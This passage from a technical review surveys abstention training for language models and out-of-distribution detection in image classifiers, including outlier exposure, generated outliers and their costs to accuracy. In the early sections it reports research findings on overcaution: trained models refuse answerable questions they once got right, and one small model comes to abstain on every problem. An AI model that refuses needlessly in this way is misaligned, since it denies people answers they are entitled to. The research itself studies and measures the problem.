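After training on maths problems, the three larger models also refused more factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. However, every question in the factual test was unanswerable, so a model that refused all factual questions would have scored 100%. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their models refused answerable factual questions. Accuracy on solvable maths mostly fell, and it fell further when more of the training problems were unanswerable. With half of them unanswerable, the Llama model's average accuracy dropped from 36% to 25%.

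Tests with invented entities can have the same gap. *HalluLens* (2025) includes questions about made-up species such as "Penapis lusitanica" and counts how often a model describes them as if they were real. A model can get a perfect score on that part by refusing to answer every question. UnknownBench avoids this by combining questions about invented concepts or false premises with answerable ones. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses UnknownBench to evaluate models on equal numbers of each.

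### Which errors a refusal habit reaches

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) measured both transfer and needless refusals, using questions about real facts. It separated two kinds of error. A model may guess the birthplace of an obscure person it has learned almost nothing about, or it may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it has learned a strong association between the two names.

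They trained Llama-3 8B to refuse 1,000 obscure questions and to keep its correct answers to 1,000 others. It then refused 82% of new obscure questions, but only 28% of questions where a strong association had misled it. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When the model was trained instead to refuse questions with misleading associations, it refused only 33% even of new questions of that kind.

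Invented entities probably resemble obscure people more than famous people like Obama, since a model has no associations with a name it has never seen. If so, training on them would mostly teach a model to refuse when a name is unfamiliar, and would do little to reduce confident errors on familiar subjects.

A model can acquire at least some of that sensitivity to unfamiliar names. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a language model trained entirely on generated text. The model declined to answer for 67% of real entities that were missing from the source material for that text, compared with 20% of equally popular entities that were included. OLMoE, a comparison model, declined for only 7% of the missing entities. When the first model did answer about a missing entity, its precision was 62%, compared with 81% for OLMoE.

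*When Silence Is Golden* (2026), however, trained models to abstain on questions about dates and periods and found that the ability was difficult to extend to other domains. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often show signs of recognising that a question is unanswerable while they work on it, but answer anyway. Training on more kinds of question would not necessarily fix that.

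### Learning to abstain from the model's own mistakes

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) train models on ordinary maths problems, with no unanswerable questions. The models earn 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and an intermediate reward c for "I don't know". Which problems count as too hard for a model therefore depends on which ones it gets wrong.

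Ordinary reinforcement learning can fail badly with this reward. A model that is usually wrong at first earns more by abstaining, and once it always abstains, it no longer produces the correct answers that would teach it to answer. With c = 0.4, a small model ended up abstaining on every training problem. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes a similar risk for models that answer from supplied documents. Its remedy is to add irrelevant documents to some answerable questions, so that the model practises answering under difficult conditions.

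Arora and colleagues change the objective. If p_S is the probability of a correct answer and p_E the probability of a wrong one, training maximises

(1 − c)·log p_S + c·log(1 − p_E).

The first term falls without limit as p_S approaches zero, so the objective always favors more attempts from a model that never succeeds. Suppose the model is right with a fixed probability q whenever it attempts a problem. If q is above c, both objectives are highest when the model always attempts the problem. If q is below c, the ordinary objective is highest when the model never attempts it, while the new one is highest when the model attempts it a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − q) of the time. With c = 0.8 and q = 0.1, that is 22%.

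On AIME, a maths competition, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Arora and colleagues also tested the model on *AbstentionBench* (2025), which covers subjects such as history and medicine and counts pointing out a flaw in the question as abstaining. They report an F1 score, which falls when a model answers questions it should decline or declines questions it should answer. The score rose from 0.472 at a low caution setting to 0.677 at the highest, compared with 0.590 for a standard model of similar size. The F1 score is better evidence of transfer than a refusal rate, because refusing every question would lower it.

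### Coverage compared with images

Near outliers are harder than far ones in text, as in images. In tests by Abbas and colleagues, generated outliers worked as well as real ones for maths and code, but for near text they gave an error 8 to 34 percentage points higher. Varied examples also help with both text and images. Generated maths problems helped a detector reject code, just as varied photographs helped image classifiers reject emoji-like icons.

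A text generator can follow a written description of a missing category, whereas GANs and most feature-space methods for images start from the known data. Developers can therefore easily cover any category they think to name, but not the others. Abstention training may generalize further, because a question on any subject can lack a necessary fact. The refusal rates reported by Cheang and colleagues suggest a limit even there, since the models mostly did not abstain when their errors resembled their correct answers.

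These experiments do not establish whether text needs fewer auxiliary examples than images. When Shi and colleagues raised the share of unanswerable problems from 1% to 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average refusal rate on unanswerable questions rose from under 20% to about 95%. But a larger share makes "I don't know" the rewarded answer more often, so the increase could come from a stronger general tendency to refuse instead of better coverage.

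## What the training costs, and whether high uncertainty is the right answer

Even if a developer solved the coverage problem and had auxiliary inputs close to every possible unfamiliar input, training on them could make the model worse at its main task. Equal class probabilities could also be the wrong answer for many of those unfamiliar inputs.

### Familiar objects under unfamiliar conditions

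A deployed classifier should still recognise familiar objects when they appear in fog, in poor light or through different cameras, while becoming uncertain about new kinds of object. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested whether outlier exposure interferes with this.

They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, and averaged three runs of each. The auxiliary images were TIN-597, a set Zhang and colleagues built for the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark. Its 597 ImageNet classes don't overlap with CIFAR or with the benchmark's unfamiliar test classes. The penalty had a weight of 0.5, as in the original outlier exposure experiments.

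Detection improved on most of the six sets of unfamiliar images, but not on MNIST digits, which look very different from photographs. Li and colleagues then measured accuracy on CIFAR-10's own classes under changed conditions, using two other photograph collections, STL-10 and CINIC-10, and a version of CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and compression. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10% across these three sets.

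The choice of auxiliary images may explain part of the drop in accuracy. STL-10 and much of CINIC-10 come from ImageNet, as do the auxiliary images in TIN-597, so the network may have learned to treat ImageNet-like images as unfamiliar. That would not explain the drop on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Li and colleagues also report a significant drop on ordinary test images, but OpenOOD v1.5, whose code they adapted, found only a small one, from 95.1% to 94.6%.

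Zhang, Feng and colleagues found a similar cost in *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) when they added random noise to test images. The table compares ordinary training with the confidence loss. The last column is the share of unfamiliar images the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the known ones.

| Known data | Auxiliary images | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, noisy images | Unfamiliar images accepted |
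|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Shrunken ImageNet | 96.1% → 96.0% | 87.4% → 72.6% | 42.0% → 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | 96.1% → 95.9% | 87.4% → 80.5% | 42.0% → 11.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Shrunken ImageNet | 81.0% → 80.2% | 56.0% → 45.5% | 74.6% → 22.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | TIN-597 | 81.0% → 80.2% | 56.0% → 46.3% | 74.6% → 26.9% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | The other 800 classes | 85.2% → 84.9% | 74.8% → 74.8% | 58.2% → 53.6% |

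Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that would miss the problem. When the ImageNet classes were the known data, the problem almost disappeared, but so did most of the benefit.

A smaller penalty gives a better trade-off between rejecting unfamiliar images and classifying noisy ones correctly. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, with no penalty, the detector accepted 35.2% of unfamiliar images and the error rate on noisy images was 9.6%. A penalty weight of 0.0005 cut the share accepted to 8.4% and raised the error rate to 13.6%. A weight a thousand times larger cut the share accepted only slightly further, to 5.6%, and raised the error rate to 18.5%.

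Zhang, Feng and colleagues also prove that the two goals can conflict. Let P be the average penalty on novel images, KL(U ‖ q). Then

loss on altered familiar images ≥ C − √(2P) − 2d,

where C is a constant that depends on the kind of model and the two sets of images. The distance d is small if models that behave alike on novel images must also behave alike on altered familiar ones. As training lowers P, the lower limit on the loss rises. A blurred dog may look much like a fox, for example, so a model that learns to be uncertain about foxes may become uncertain about blurred dogs.

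If d is large, the right-hand side can be negative, and the theorem then implies nothing. The theorem also bounds the loss rather than the accuracy. With ten classes, a model that assigns 19% probability to the correct class and 9% to each of the others has a high loss but still picks the correct class. The theorem therefore makes a conflict plausible, but the evidence that accuracy falls comes from the experiments.

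### Generated outliers, and a remedy that may not need them

Gao, He and Pu (2024), in *Enhancing OOD Detection Using Latent Diffusion*, report that training on generated outliers lowers accuracy on the known classes. On CIFAR-100, a network trained with VOS, which generates outliers as feature vectors, scored 74.0%, compared with 76.2% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the scores were 94.3% and 94.7%. They observed a similar loss with Dream-OOD, which generates outliers as pictures, but they list its CIFAR-100 accuracy, 78.9%, without a matching figure from ordinary training.

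Other measurements show a smaller loss of accuracy. In OpenOOD v1.5, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 77.20% with VOS and 77.25% with ordinary training. One difference between the studies is that Gao and colleagues enlarged the images from 32 to 224 pixels across. Most training methods in OpenOOD lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But with 200 ImageNet classes as the known data, one method that learns from unlabelled outliers reduced accuracy from 86.4% to 68.1%.

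Gao and colleagues try to prevent the loss with knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one, here a pretrained vision transformer. The small network learns to match the transformer's class probabilities and features on the known data, while two further loss terms make the features of known images statistically independent of the outliers. The table shows what each part contributed on CIFAR-100.

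| Training | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2% | 80.9% |
| Outliers only | 75.1% | 80.1% |
| Distillation only | 77.4% | 83.5% |
| Both, mean of three runs | 76.9% | 83.4% |
| Both, best of three runs | 76.8% | 84.9% |

Distillation restored accuracy, but it also accounted for nearly all of the improvement in detection. Without it, the outliers slightly worsened both accuracy and detection. A developer with access to a good large network might therefore get most of the benefit without generating any outliers.

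Training with generated outliers also takes longer. Gao and colleagues needed 2.4 hours to train an ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier and 12.6 hours with VOS. Their own method took 9.2 hours, including half an hour to generate 300 outliers. Dream-OOD's developers reported about 27 hours, including 10 to generate 100,000 pictures.

### A "B" shown to a digit classifier

A model can still have useful knowledge about an unfamiliar input. If a digit classifier is shown the letter "B", the most sensible reading is a badly written 8. It could also be a 1 and a 3 squashed together, but it is certainly not a 2. A model that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10% discards this information.

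Whether the loss matters depends on what the user needs. A machine that reads postcodes made up only of digits should guess 8, because a strange shape is still probably a digit. If the postcodes can also contain letters, it is more useful to report that the shape may not be a digit. Giving every digit equal probability works tolerably well in the second case but badly in the first.

Even the ideal result of the confidence loss preserves little of the "B"'s resemblance to an 8. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the "B" came from the digit data and, if it did, a 90% chance that it is an 8. The optimal probability is then 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95/10 = 14% for "8" and about 9.5% for "2". The model still ranks 8 first, but a small error in training could reverse the order.

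Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, make the same objection to outlier exposure. Their example is a school bus shown to a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks, which should give "truck" a higher probability than "cat". They replace the target of equal probabilities with the model's own prediction, softened by temperature scaling. The model learns the temperature during training, within a range of 1 to 10.

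If the bus gets a score of 4 for "truck" and 1 for each animal, the model's probability of "truck" is 91%. With T = 4, the target for "truck" drops to 51%, which is still higher than the target for any animal. This difference can still fade during training, because each new target is a softened version of the model's latest prediction. When T is above 1, softening leaves a prediction unchanged only if all its probabilities are equal.

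The new targets reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted, where "near" and "far" refer to how closely those images resemble the known data.

| Known data | Near: equal probabilities | Near: softened targets | Far: equal probabilities | Far: softened targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 17.4% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.7% | 30.1% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | 52.6% | 50.8% | 35.2% | 33.1% |

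Accuracy on the known classes was also slightly higher than with equal probabilities in all three cases. But it isn't clear that keeping the resemblance caused the improvement. The largest gain was on images far from CIFAR-100, such as digits and textures, which resemble the known classes least. Random soft targets, which contain no information about resemblance, achieved about half of that gain, lowering the error on these images to 50.2%.

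### Uncertain inputs and unfamiliar inputs

Li and colleagues make a more general objection. A classifier's uncertainty is about which known class to choose, while OOD detection is about whether the input came from the known distribution. A classifier can therefore be uncertain about an input from that distribution or confident about one from outside it.

A good classifier can be uncertain about familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects but have only one official label, so the classifier should divide its probability among the possible labels. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with images of unfamiliar classes, uncertainty scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 60%.

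Models can also be confident on unfamiliar inputs. A network that Li and colleagues trained to tell cars from trucks labelled dogs as trucks with the same confidence it had for real trucks. Across 14 large ImageNet classifiers and three sets of unfamiliar images, a detector based on confidence accepted an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar images as familiar. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another also accepted 95.6% of sentence pairs from a different dataset, built from image captions.

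Most of these classifiers had never trained on outliers, and auxiliary inputs do add information about what lies outside the known classes. Li and colleagues reply that the model still has only known classes to choose from, and that features that expose one kind of outlier often fail on another. More varied auxiliary inputs could help with the features, but a single confidence value would still mix ambiguity with unfamiliarity.

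### Reporting the class and the novelty separately

A model can avoid that mixture by producing a separate OOD score. For the "B", the class probabilities could indicate that the shape is probably an 8 if it is a digit, while the OOD score indicates that it probably isn't one. The energy margin works this way, since its optimum leaves the class probabilities unchanged.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues do the same with a Dirichlet distribution, whose spread serves as the OOD score. With two classes, the parameters (90, 10) and (9, 1) both give the first class a mean probability of 90%, but the standard deviation is 3 percentage points in one case and 9 in the other. Prior networks train towards a flat Dirichlet on auxiliary inputs, which also makes the class probabilities equal. Zhang, Feng and colleagues instead fine-tune an existing classifier with three terms:

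- The usual classification loss on labelled data.
- A penalty on each auxiliary image until the spread exceeds its original value by a set margin.
- A penalty for changing the class probabilities that the classifier gave that image before fine-tuning.

With CIFAR-10 as the known data and shrunken ImageNet as the auxiliary set, accuracy on noisy images was 88.0%, compared with 87.4% for ordinary training. The detector accepted only 5.9% of unfamiliar images. The confidence loss had detected unfamiliar images about as well, but its accuracy was 72.6%.

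Another test supports the view that the target causes much of the harm. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues added the third term to the energy margin, accuracy on noisy images rose from 79.0% to 87.5%, while the share of unfamiliar images accepted rose only from 3.6% to 6.2%. When they added it to the confidence loss, accuracy recovered similarly, but the share accepted rose from 6.6% to 29.6%. A model trained with the confidence loss can signal novelty only through its class probabilities, so it can't detect outliers well while keeping those probabilities as they were.

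As with the energy margin, software that reads only the class probabilities would get no warning about unfamiliar images.

A reject class makes the warning one of the class probabilities. For the same "B", the network would ideally give 95% to "none of these" and 4.5% to "8". But a reject class depends heavily on the examples used to train it. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the reject class. It rejected bottles and cans, which are like cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The network failed because two kinds of object make a very narrow auxiliary set, not because the reject class itself is flawed.

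Regression models can output a prediction and its uncertainty separately. Noise contrastive priors aim to keep the predicted mean close to a nearby label while widening the error bars on unfamiliar inputs. A model of flight delays can then predict a 15-minute delay for an unusual flight, with error bars wide enough to show that the true delay could be very different.

### Methods that need no auxiliary inputs

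Other methods use no auxiliary inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) notes that detectors added to a finished classifier require no retraining and preserve its accuracy. These methods instead rely on an assumption about how the model behaves on inputs unlike its training data.

Plain ensembles assume that separately trained networks will disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the training data grow, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They demonstrated this with a Bayesian last layer that classified ImageNet features as aeroplanes, dogs or trucks. With more training data, uncertainty in the layer's weights fell and detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse.

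This argument applies when familiar data determine the model everywhere, as they nearly do for a single layer on fixed features. It does not apply to the one-dimensional digit network, because more data at its two training points would never determine the weight w.

**Distance-aware networks** become less certain as an input's features move away from those of the training data. Training is meant to preserve differences between inputs, so that a new kind of object does not get the same features as a known one. This assumes that distance in feature space corresponds to novelty. Li and colleagues found two problems with this assumption in ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Some unfamiliar images had features that could not be separated from those of familiar images, even by a linear classifier trained on the unfamiliar ones. Many other features were irrelevant and made the distances less informative.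 Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of a distance score by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions for one set of outliers made detection worse on others.

Density models rely on unfamiliar inputs falling where training examples are rare. A posterior network, for example, estimates the density of each class in feature space and converts these densities into Dirichlet parameters. Where the densities are close to zero, the output is close to a flat Dirichlet.

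Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show that even a perfect density model can be a poor detector of novel inputs. Familiar inputs are normally distributed around 0 and novel ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The density model gives −2 and 2 the same score, and its AUROC is 85.5%. Ranking inputs by value, with larger values treated as more likely to be novel, gives an AUROC of 92.1%.

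A developer can choose that better rule only by knowing where the novelties lie, and auxiliary inputs supply that kind of information. If the novelties are centred on −2 instead, the rule's AUROC falls to 7.9%, while the density model still gets 85.5%. Training on auxiliary inputs can therefore outperform a density model when those inputs resemble the real novelties, but it can do much worse when they don't.

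The main comparison in OpenOOD v1.5 leaves out plain ensembles, distance-aware networks and posterior networks, but includes simpler scores based on density and distance, which use the features of an ordinary classifier. The table gives AUROC.

| Method | CIFAR-10: near / far | CIFAR-100: near / far | 200 ImageNet classes: near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 88.0% / 90.7% | 80.3% / 77.8% | 83.3% / 90.1% |
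| Distance to the nearest class, using Gaussians | 84.2% / 89.7% | 58.7% / 69.4% | 61.9% / 74.7% |
| The same, relative to a Gaussian for all the data | 89.8% / 92.2% | 80.2% / 82.9% | 82.6% / 88.1% |
| VOS | 87.7% / 90.8% | 80.9% / 81.3% | 82.5% / 91.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8% / 96.0% | 88.3% / 81.4% | 84.8% / 89.0% |

Outlier exposure was clearly the best of these on CIFAR-10 and on images near CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues attribute its CIFAR-100 result to the similarity between TIN-597 and one of the near test sets. On images far from the ImageNet classes, outlier exposure did worse than confidence alone. A nearest-neighbour score, which also needs no outliers, reached 93.2% there. The closest comparison with ordinary ensembles is a test by Țifrea and colleagues on held-out CIFAR-10 classes, in which an ensemble did almost as well as outlier exposure.

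The conflict between detecting new objects and recognising familiar ones under new conditions remains even without auxiliary inputs. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test for classifiers of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but counted corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of those classes as familiar. For near outliers, the AUROC of the confidence score fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, because the classifier was also uncertain about many of the altered familiar images. AugMix, a method that trains on varied distortions of the labelled images, raised the AUROC to 63.1% and accuracy on the full mixture of familiar images from 54.4% to 57.5%.
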